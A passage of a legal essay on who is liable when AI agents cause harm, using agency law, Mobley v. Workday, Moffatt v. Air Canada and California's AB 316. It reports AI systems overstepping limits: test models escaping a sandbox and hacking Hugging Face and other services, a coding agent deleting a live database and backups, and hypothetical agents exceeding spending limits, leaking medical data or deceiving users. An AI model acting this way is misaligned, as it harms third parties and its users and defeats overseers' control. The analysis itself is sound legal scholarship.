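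In July 2026 it emerged that this had happened at two AI companies. One of OpenAI's systems had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found similar incidents. It had told the models in their prompts that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Techdirt reports that commentators generally think hacking charges are unlikely, because the Act requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

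Some people compared these incidents with the Morris worm of 1988, which spread much further than its author, Robert Morris, had expected and disabled a large part of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the same Act in 1991, requiring proof only that he had meant to access the computers, not that he had meant to damage them. But Morris released a program he had built to enter other people's machines, whereas the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their software was contained.

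So if the law treats an AI agent as a tool, there may be no one to convict for a crime it carries out. That is less troubling than it sounds, because criminal law ordinarily does not punish people who neither intended a harm nor knowingly risked it, and a company cannot easily claim ignorance the second time its software escapes. Victims can also sue for negligence, which does not require intent, and a company that tests hacking software behind a faulty barrier has created an obvious risk.

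Negligence also has difficulty with surprising behaviour, because it covers only harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. However, a defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Anyone who builds software that reads private mail and writes to strangers can predict that it will sometimes send the wrong thing to the wrong person, even though nobody could have predicted that Ana's AI agent would send that letter to that hotel.

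Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* considers the harder case, in which reasonable care cannot remove the risk. If the user, the provider and the developer were all careful, nobody was negligent and the injured person bears the loss. Strict product liability could compensate the injured person, since it depends on the product rather than the company's conduct. Even the EU directive solves the problem only partly, because a company can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Some failures of AI models may qualify for this defence.

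More often, somebody was careless but the victim can't tell who. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that model trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, which makes it hard to prove what caused a particular failure. In Ben's case, the model's trainer, the provider and Ana can each blame the other two, because the model may have misread the email about his allergy, the provider's scaffolding may have cut the email short, or Ana may have given a confusing instruction.

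*Acting with AI* (2026) draws on the rules for people who cause harm together, which can make someone liable for substantially helping another person's wrongdoing. It proposes that courts consider who controlled and authorised the software, who relied on it, what they could foresee and how far the software departed from its task. These are sensible questions for dividing the blame, but the rules themselves fit less well because they normally require a first wrongdoer whom the others helped, and a tool cannot be a wrongdoer.

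Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* focuses instead on which person or company was in the best position to prevent the harm. The provider was probably in the best position to prevent the booking of the $900 room. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the price with Ana's limit before the payment went through, even if the model misread her request. Ana could have watched the whole booking, but that would have removed most of the reason to use an AI agent.

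A court could deal with the missing evidence as the California Supreme Court did in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court let him proceed against all of them and left it to each to explain what had happened. Ben is in a similar position, since the provider and perhaps the developer have logs he has never seen. But the hospital staff had all been responsible for the same patient, and a developer that supplied a model to thousands of companies could fairly reply that it had never had Ben, or Ana's booking, in its care.

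## When an AI agent is treated like a human agent

If Ana had sent a human assistant to book her room, a court would ask what she had told the assistant as well as what the hotel had seen. Her $400 limit would matter from the start, whereas a court that treated the software as her tool could mostly ignore it. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with helpers who misunderstand or ignore their instructions. Some scholars want to apply it to AI agents, although the leading summary of agency law says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent.

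### How agency law works between people

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agency relationship depends on agreement and control. A human assistant who tells Ana "fine, I'll book it" has agreed, even if he is doing it as a favour. Ana has control if she can change his instructions while he works. With an AI agent, the closest equivalents to agreement and control are the prompt that starts the task and the button that stops it.

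Once two people have this relationship, several rules apply. (Some of the examples come from Riedl and Desai.)

| Rule | Between people | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority: a legal agent can commit the principal to what he reasonably believes she wants | An assistant who may spend $100 on overnight delivery picks a $95 courier | Ana's AI agent picks any refundable room for $400 or less |
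| Apparent authority: the principal must honour a deal if her own words or conduct led an outsider to believe, reasonably, that the legal agent could make it | A shop introduces its buyer to a supplier but secretly caps her orders, and she exceeds the cap | A shop's sales chatbot offers a bigger discount than its hidden instructions allow |
| Ratification: the principal approves an unauthorised act afterwards | A collector keeps a painting that his assistant had no permission to buy | A business honours a price that its software got wrong |
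| Employer's liability: an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work | A delivery driver hits a cyclist on his round | A clinic's AI agent carelessly tells a patient to double a dose |
| Loyalty: a legal agent must put the principal's interests first | A buyer gets goods for $9,000, charges his principal $10,000 and breaks this duty by keeping the rest | Software picks a $450 item over the same item at $425 because the dearer seller has a deal with the provider |
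| Obedience: a legal agent must follow lawful instructions | An estate agent may not accept an offer below the seller's minimum | An AI agent told to draft an email may not send it |
| Disclosure: a legal agent must tell the principal what she would want to know | A broker tells his client that the seller is his brother | An AI agent reports that it found no refundable rooms |
| Imputed knowledge: the law treats the principal as knowing what the legal agent learned, if it matters to his job | A tenant tells the building manager about a broken stair, so the landlord counts as knowing | The tenant emails the landlord's AI agent instead |

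The rules on authority, ratification and employers mainly protect outsiders. The duties of loyalty, obedience and disclosure protect the principal, and a legal agent who breaks them may have to pay her. Riedl and Desai explain that if the assistant with the parcel spent $150, he would owe the extra $50. An AI agent has no money to pay her with.

### The argument for the label

Under an official comment in the Restatement, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and is, "at present", an instrument of the people who use it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the words "at present" allow for a different rule later. He adds that the drafters cited only one article for their view and ignored earlier scholarship against it. Even so, he says the apparent consensus among lawyers supports the Restatement. Courts do not have to follow a Restatement,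 but a judge would need a good reason to reject this one.

Supporters of the agent label can argue that the law should apply the same rules to an AI agent as to a broker, because both act for someone, under that person's control, and their actions change that person's legal position.

The Restatement requires an agent to agree to act for the principal. Ana's AI agent looked for a room because she wanted one, but it never agreed to work for her and could not have done so. Agreement matters because a human assistant who agrees to help takes on duties of loyalty and obedience, while software takes on no duties when someone sends it a prompt. Ana's AI agent also may not be acting only for her. Kolt notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that such software might use a user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models.

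On control, the lawyer Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law has always expected legal agents to use their own judgement and sometimes to disobey. This is a good answer to the objection that AI agents are too unpredictable for anyone to control, but it doesn't settle whose control counts. Ana chose the goal, while the provider wrote the scaffolding, picked the model and can change either without asking her. If control identifies the principal, the provider has at least as good a claim to that role as Ana. Control over people also depends on penalties, and Kolt doubts that these would work on software.

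AI agents can change people's legal position, since the electronic-agent statutes already let programs form contracts. But a vending machine also forms contracts for its owner, and nobody calls it a legal agent. A human agent such as a broker is different because his own legal position changes too. If he exceeds his authority, he may owe money to his principal or to the outsider he dealt with. Software owns nothing, and nobody can sue it unless the law makes it a legal person.

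In 2001, Anthony Bellia wrote that giving shopping bots actual authority would create a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". He believed that bots followed their programmers' instructions and exercised no judgement. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date, because AI systems can now deceive people and withhold information strategically. He is right, but a system can exercise judgement and still owe no duties and have nothing to lose.

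Shawn Bayern objects on practical grounds that agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms", in a passage that Kolt quotes. A court can decide whether Ana owes $900 by asking what the hotel reasonably understood, without first working out what a program believed. This objection is persuasive when the hotel knows nothing about Ana's instructions, but less so when it knows that it is dealing with software that works within limits, because agency law has long-established rules on when an outsider may trust a go-between.

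The most serious objection comes from Simon Chesterman, also quoted by Kolt. A principal is generally not liable for what a legal agent does beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, because the agent is then personally liable. Software cannot be held liable, so treating it as an agent would leave nobody liable when it did something its user had not authorised, which is when people most need to know who pays.

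### Three uses of agency law

Samir Chopra and Laurence White nonetheless argue for applying agency law in full. Their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, suggests that the law could treat programs as "constructive agents", which are legal agents even though they do not meet the usual definition. This is meant more to protect the people who use and deal with programs than to give programs rights. Kolt cites the book for the idea that agency is a spectrum, which he suggests could reconcile the two sides. The case for applying agency law would then grow stronger as software became more autonomous.

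Chopra and White's proposal has an advantage for users, who would not automatically have to honour everything their software did. But each time the law released a user, the loss would fall on whoever had dealt with the software, and they would have no one else to sue. The proposal would therefore need to add insurance or a right to sue the provider.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin use the comparison differently in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They point out that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. If software has no intentions, a company might avoid those rules by using software instead of staff. As Kolt summarises their answer, the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents or judge them by objective standards, such as reasonable care. The people and organisations behind the software would have to meet that standard, so the software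 would not need beliefs or money of its own.

In Ana's case, a judge could ask whether a sensible assistant given her instructions would have booked the $900 room. A sensible assistant would not have, so the judge could then ask who should have prevented the booking. This is the most useful of the proposals for a court because it uses only the part of agency law that software can satisfy, which is a standard of conduct. It doesn't establish whether Ana, the provider or the developer is responsible, so the court would still have to work out who had control over the failure.

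Kolt, and Riedl and Desai of Georgia Tech, use agency law mainly to find problems before they reach a court. Kolt calls it an "analytic lens" and says he is not examining whether it applies to AI agents directly. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say which site, products or sales methods would be acceptable. Under the Restatement, a human agent would have to infer what the principal wanted, and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be less certain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, though too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

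Riedl and Desai looked for duties that engineers had missed. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a user asks only for a price under $500, and an AI agent buys the $450 item instead of the $425 one. The agent could seem to meet all three standards, since it stayed under the limit and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this because of a side deal would have broken the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to the aims of training, along with a duty to tell outsiders whom the software is acting for.

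In their later article, Desai and Riedl also rely on application programming interfaces, or APIs, which define the requests that one computer system will accept from another. An API can block actions that an AI agent's training failed to discourage. This is stronger than a legal duty in one respect, because it works before harm occurs. However, an API helps Ana only if somebody built the right limit into it, and it doesn't settle who pays if nobody did.

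### Workday as the employers' legal agent

The best-known American case on AI and agency law, *Mobley v. Workday*, avoids most of these difficulties because the alleged legal agent is a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

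The federal laws against job discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it. She found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged such delegation to Workday, whose software he said rejected some applicants and recommended others.

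Lin distinguished this from ordinary software. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, but the company that made the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also imagined a vendor that secretly designed its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know about the design could not have discriminated intentionally, so without agency liability it seemed nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

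The defendant in the case is Workday, not its software. Workday signed contracts to screen applicants, so it could agree to act for the employers, and it has money and can appear in court. It used the software to do the work. Some of the language around the case still suggests that the software itself is the agent. Lin wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one", and Chang (2026) ends *Algorithm as Agent* by declaring that "the algorithm was always the agent". But Chang's own legal analysis applies the Restatement's definition to Workday.

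Control is harder to show, since employers cannot inspect how Workday's software ranks people. Lin used the absence of tight control as a reason to hold Workday liable separately from its customers. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can reconfigure features, override decisions or end the contract. The right to override a decision is good evidence of control, but the right to end a contract is little evidence of it, because nearly every customer has that right.

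Chang would also treat a vendor as a legal agent if its software only makes recommendations but recruiters almost always follow them. A company that publishes a model for employers to run themselves would not be a legal agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. By the same reasoning, if Ana ran such a model on her own laptop, there would be no provider to treat as her legal agent.

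In her 2024 order, Lin decided only that Mobley had alleged enough for the case to continue. She dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but kept his disparate impact claims, which allege that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026 she kept the age claim again but dismissed some claims under California law, HR Dive reported.

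The plaintiffs then rewrote the California claims, and in June the judge let them proceed. She held that Workday is directly responsible for what it does on employers' behalf, whether or not the employers are also liable, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that by early July she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, and that the parties were still exchanging evidence. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

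Agency law usually makes a principal liable for what a legal agent does. The discrimination statutes less commonly make the legal agent itself liable as if it were the employer, and no similar statute covers hotel bookings. Even so, *Mobley* suggests a better way to fit Ana's case into agency law: treat the provider as her legal agent, much like a travel agency, and the software as the provider's tool. The provider's terms of service might say that it is not her agent, but, as Chang notes, the relationship under the Restatement depends on how the parties actually deal with each other, not on what they call it.

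### Ana's booking and Ben's illness

Ana's AI agent had no actual authority to book the room. She asked for a refundable room at no more than $400, and no sensible human assistant would have taken that as permission to book a non-refundable one at $900. An assistant who found nothing within the limit would have gone back to her. A court could compare the AI agent with a human assistant in this way without deciding whether software has beliefs.

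Apparent authority depends on what the hotel believed. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that the outsider's belief must be reasonable and must come from something the principal did. An assistant cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Ana never spoke to the hotel, and the software typed in her name and card number. The hotel can reply that she gave the software her card and email account, which allowed it to make a convincing booking. If she had also linked it to her account with the hotel, the hotel's argument would be strong.

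If the AI agent looked like an ordinary browser, the hotel thought it was dealing with Ana herself, so it had no belief about an agent's authority. A related rule in the Restatement, estoppel, fits better. Someone who carelessly leads an outsider to think that a deal is on her account is liable if the outsider justifiably relies on that belief and ends up worse off because of it. The hotel would be worse off if it had held the room and turned other guests away, but probably not if Ana cancelled within minutes.

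Ana would most likely owe the hotel for the room, as she would if the software were her tool. Agency law gives her a better chance of avoiding the charge, either by showing that the hotel knew or should have known about her limit or by showing that she cancelled before it relied on the booking. It would also let her claim the extra $500 from a human assistant. That claim is worthless against software, so she would bear the extra $500 herself unless the provider were the legal agent.

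Ana could lose her defence by ratifying the booking. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal who approves an unauthorised act is bound as if she had authorised it beforehand. The principal must know what she is approving, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". If Ana learned of the price and terms and then slept in the room, she would have to pay that price.

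Even this rule is hard to apply to software. The American Law Institute describes a Ninth Circuit case about an unauthorised text-message advertisement. The court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that had not been their agent. Ana's hotel could avoid this problem by arguing that she accepted the booking herself when she checked in. That argument supports Bayern's view that courts can often manage without agency law.

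The rule on employers would matter more to Ben, who fell ill after the AI agent told the restaurant that neither guest had allergies. If the software counted as Ana's employee, she would have to pay for its carelessness even if she had been careful herself. But an employee is someone whose principal has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. A federal appeals court that Chang quotes calls this control "much more significant and intrusive" than the control that creates an ordinary agency relationship. Ana could set the task but had little say in how the software did it. The provider fits the role of employer better, as does a business that writes detailed instructions for its own customer-service software.

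Employers are not liable for wrongs that employees commit for their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Margaret Radin, another law professor whom Kolt quotes, wrote that a computer would not go off "on a frolic of its own". If she is right, employers' liability would be stricter for software than for people. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers to finish its task, its employer could not easily call the break-in a frolic. Negligence law might excuse a careful company for behaviour that nobody foresaw, but employers' liability would not.

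### What the AI agent knew and what it passed on

Suppose the medical letter in Ana's inbox contained a diagnosis and she had not yet opened it. If the AI agent read the letter while looking for travel dates, the law could impute knowledge of the diagnosis to her, treating her as if she knew it. A court should not do so for the hotel booking, because the diagnosis has nothing to do with that task. But if she had also asked the AI agent to buy travel insurance, and the AI agent declared that she had no medical conditions, the insurer could argue that she knew the statement was false and refuse to pay for her treatment.

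That would be harsh, but without the rule, people could avoid inconvenient facts by having someone else read their post. However, the rule assumes that a legal agent will pass on what matters, and an AI agent may open hundreds of messages and report on three. A court that applied the rule to software should therefore limit it to facts that the software used or that a competent assistant would have mentioned. Kolt warns that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows". An action log could show that the agent opened the letter, but not whether it took the diagnosis into account.

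Who the principal is matters just as much. If the software were the provider's legal agent, the provider might count as knowing what was in millions of users' inboxes and conversations. Someone suing the provider for failing to report a dangerous user could then argue that it knew of the danger, even if no employee had read the messages. If the hotel used its own AI agent to read guests' emails, the hotel might count as knowing about Ana's heart condition as soon as the letter arrived.

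A human assistant who sent the letter to the hotel would have wronged Ana, though perhaps not by breaking the duty of confidence. The Restatement forbids a legal agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party". An assistant who attached the letter to get her a suitable room would have been acting for her, however badly. His clearer wrong would have been to exceed his authority, since nobody had asked him to send medical records. Unlike the software, he might owe her damages.

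The limit on the AI agent's authority could still support Ana's argument that she never voluntarily disclosed the letter. The hotel might answer that the agent had apparent authority to write to it. But that doctrine protects outsiders who rely on a reasonable belief that an agent has authority, and the hotel did not need the letter to provide a room. The same reasoning would help Ana keep a lawyer's email privileged if the software sent it by mistake, although it would not get either document back.

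The duty of confidence fits much better if the provider is the legal agent and uses the letter to train its next model. The provider would then be using the letter for its own purposes and would need Ana's consent. Under the Restatement, consent counts only if the legal agent acted in good faith and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect her decision. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause in the terms of service allowing the provider to use "content" to "improve our services" might not meet that standard for a medical letter that Ana had never opened.

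## When an AI agent is treated as a separate actor

If the law treated an AI agent as a separate actor, like an independent contractor or a company, the software would be liable for what it did, and its user, provider and developer might not be. A plumber hired as an independent contractor decides how to do the job his customer has chosen. If he carelessly floods the flat below, the neighbours normally have to claim against him, not his customer. A company is separate from its owners in a stronger sense because it is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested.

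Hiring even a human contractor does not fully protect a customer from liability. Someone who hires an obviously incompetent plumber is liable for her own carelessness in choosing him. A company that blamed its software would likewise have to explain why it released the software.

### The chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website the same day. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

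In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He thought it made no difference that the chatbot was interactive, because it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

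The phrase "a separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of the airline's position. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That argument would have failed even if a human had given the information, since a company is normally liable for what its call-centre staff tell customers. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them. So the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not consider a serious argument that software can be responsible for itself.

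### What AB 316 forbids

In California, defendants may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and it is not a defence. This rule, enacted by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. As an example of an attempt, it cited a news report on Moffatt's case that attributed Rivers's phrase to the airline. Legislators were therefore acting as a precaution, and they were more concerned about injuries than bookings. A statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), quotes the bill's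 author on AI that had coaxed children into self-harm.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done. The final text lets defendants raise "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that "any other person or entity" was at fault.

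The section removes an excuse but does not give injured people a new claim. Ben, who fell ill after the AI agent gave the restaurant the wrong message about his allergy, would still have to prove negligence or a defective product. The section also does not rank the people it covers by responsibility. Because Ana "used" the AI agent, she could not defend herself by arguing that the software had acted on its own, and neither could the provider. But each could still blame the other, and both could argue that nobody could have foreseen the message.

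The argument that harm was unforeseeable is close to the forbidden argument that the AI acted alone. A provider might say that its model had never done anything similar and that no test had predicted it. That is evidence about foreseeability, but a jury may hear it as the forbidden argument. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is fair. It should stop a company from blaming its software, but the company can still argue that the software's behaviour was unforeseeable.

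### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejected the label more bluntly. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his reply. Ferguson said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman, and he dismissed the idea that AI agents "have wills and desires of their own". He said that in many cases where companies had announced that a system broke loose, the audit trails showed that it had followed instructions. He compared the technology to a hammer and said that "the man who wielded" it "ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct".

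These remarks describe how Ferguson wants to use his agency's existing powers, and they do not bind a court. But Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that, within days, reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Ferguson's view of who should be liable is also narrower than it sounds. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service whose software could generate fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Ferguson thought a company selling a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law with it. Both times, he looked for the person who directed the harm. The hammer comparison therefore works well when someone orders an AI agent to do damage. It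 is less helpful for Ana's booking, because a hammer hits what its owner swings it at, whereas the agent booked a room Ana hadn't asked for.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. While trying to fix it, the agent deleted the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted PocketOS and its customers. The company eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

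When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the AI agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. He called this a confession. A language model can produce an apology on request, even one that may sound like the work of a responsible actor, and this one did not give the car rental businesses anyone to claim against.

Several companies could have prevented the deletion. Brinsa points out that PocketOS had given the AI agent explicit safety rules, but had also left it access to a credential that could delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, did not require a second confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. If the AI agent were an independent contractor, each company could blame it instead. A human contractor would at least have had a reason to ask before deleting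 anything, because he could lose his fee, his reputation and perhaps his savings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike PocketOS, which had chosen to use an AI agent, Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's models to hack its site in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, could attack computer systems. It had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally stop such attacks. The models took answers to the test from Hugging Face's live database and got into accounts on four other services.

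Ferguson's claim that people had instructed the software is only partly true of the Hugging Face breach. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish write in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that the models breached Hugging Face with no direct human instruction. OpenAI had told them to find and exploit weaknesses, but not at Hugging Face. Even so, a company that tells its models to hack and switches off the safeguards has accepted a risk that they will hack someone, whether or not it chose the victim.

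eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* includes the point that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing. This is a strong reason to reject the separate-actor label. If the models were responsible for themselves, a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and it would gain most from doing so in its most dangerous work.

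Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology then sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's computer crime law and uses AB 316 to preempt the argument that the AI agents did the hacking by themselves. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

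AB 316 may help the nonprofit less than it hopes. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and removing a defence does not prove what OpenAI knew. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the company whose systems the models entered is not a plaintiff.

### The case for making software a legal person

The law has sometimes treated a thing as the wrongdoer to help victims. Under US maritime law, someone whose boat is damaged in a collision can sue the other ship itself. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision its pilot caused, even though New York law had forced the owners to take a pilot. This works because a court can seize and sell a ship.

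In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that a program could not compensate anyone if it managed the property badly. Solum answered that it could be insured. He saw no reason in principle to rule out a program that did the job competently because it lacked a human body or bank balance.

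In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal. In 2020 the Parliament instead recommended that the law treat AI systems as having no legal personality, hold operators of high-risk systems liable and require them to have insurance.

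Shawn Bayern, the law professor who objects to using agency law for algorithms, argues that software may be able to get most of the effects of legal personhood without a new law. Someone could set up a limited liability company whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control a company that is still a legal person. Many state statutes dissolve a company that has no members for a certain period, and lawyers disagree about whether an operating agreement can avoid this. Bayern's scheme has a clear advantage over bare personhood because a company can have a bank account, but the company can pay only what somebody has put into the account or what the program has earned.

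Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), about future systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals that conflict with ours. Using game theory, they argue that such systems and humans would each have reason to strike first, because neither could trust the other to hold back. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could profit from many small trades and would lose that income by fighting. The argument depends on systems that have long-term goals and plan for them. It gives little reason to make Ana's hotel-booking agent a legal person, since the agent has no income of its own to protect.

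*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a middle position. Kolt imagines a founder who leaves AI agents to do the work of a start-up unsupervised. One might break a website's terms while collecting data, and another might mislead investors. Kolt says such software is already a "de facto" subject of law, because its conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever its legal status. He notes that new safety statutes in California and New York refer to AI conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. Legislators can therefore describe what software must not do without making it a legal person, and penalize a company for violations.

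### No money and nothing to fear

The case for personhood is weakest on compensation. Personhood alone would not give an AI agent any assets, and its provider would have a reason to keep those assets small. The briefing on AB 316 quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that people and companies who have profited from AI might avoid liability for the harm it does. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly argued in 2017 that people could use electronic persons as liability shields.

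The law also lets companies shield their owners, as supporters can reply, but that protection has limits. Courts can sometimes make shareholders pay if they abuse the company form, for example by mixing the company's money with their own, and the people who run a company may be liable for their own acts. A legislature that created electronic persons would need equivalent rules. If it made the provider fund the software and held it liable for underfunding it, it would bring back most of the liability that the new status had removed.

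Punishment is another difficulty. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. This stopped the prototype from attacking anyone else, but it would not make any other AI model behave better. Fear of liability influences the people who decide what to build and when to release it, and they would have less reason to be careful if courts fined the software instead.

It is also unclear who the defendant would be. Several models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and a provider can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each with different instructions. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 article on liability by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, addresses this question. A court could treat the model, the copy or the task as the legal person, but if it chose the task, the defendant would no longer exist once the task was finished.

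### States that have ruled it out

Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood without waiting for a court to consider it. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI, like animals and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies, including courts, from recognising AI as a legal person. The legislators were also concerned about personhood for rivers, lakes and animals.

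These laws block the strongest form of the separate-actor label, but they do not determine who pays for what an AI agent does. They also may not stop Bayern's scheme, because a limited liability company is already a legal person and the software would only run it. To address both points, a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have barred AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers, and made the owner or user responsible for harm. That rule could be hard on Ana, who can do much less than the provider to prevent a mistake.

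### Insurance in place of assets

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of the penniless defendant. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses it for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find out which piece of software failed, so a similar rule would help Ben.

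However, an AI agent with no money cannot buy an insurance policy. If the law required the provider to buy it, the provider would pay for the AI agent's mistakes through its premiums, and the AI agent would not need to be a legal person. Premiums could also encourage providers to be careful, as long as insurers charged more for products that spend money without asking.

Insurers may find that hard to price. One faulty update could cause thousands of AI agents to make the same mistake on the same day, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. A policy also has a limit and exclusions, so an insurer might pay for Ben's hospital bill and refuse to cover the disclosure of Ana's letter.

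A dedicated fund could compensate victims whom insurance did not cover, including people who could not identify the AI agent or whose provider had gone bankrupt. The United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for it, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A levy on AI providers could pay for a similar fund, but a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also suggested that those who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. That arrangement would be good for Ben only if the fund paid his full losses.

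### Ana's booking

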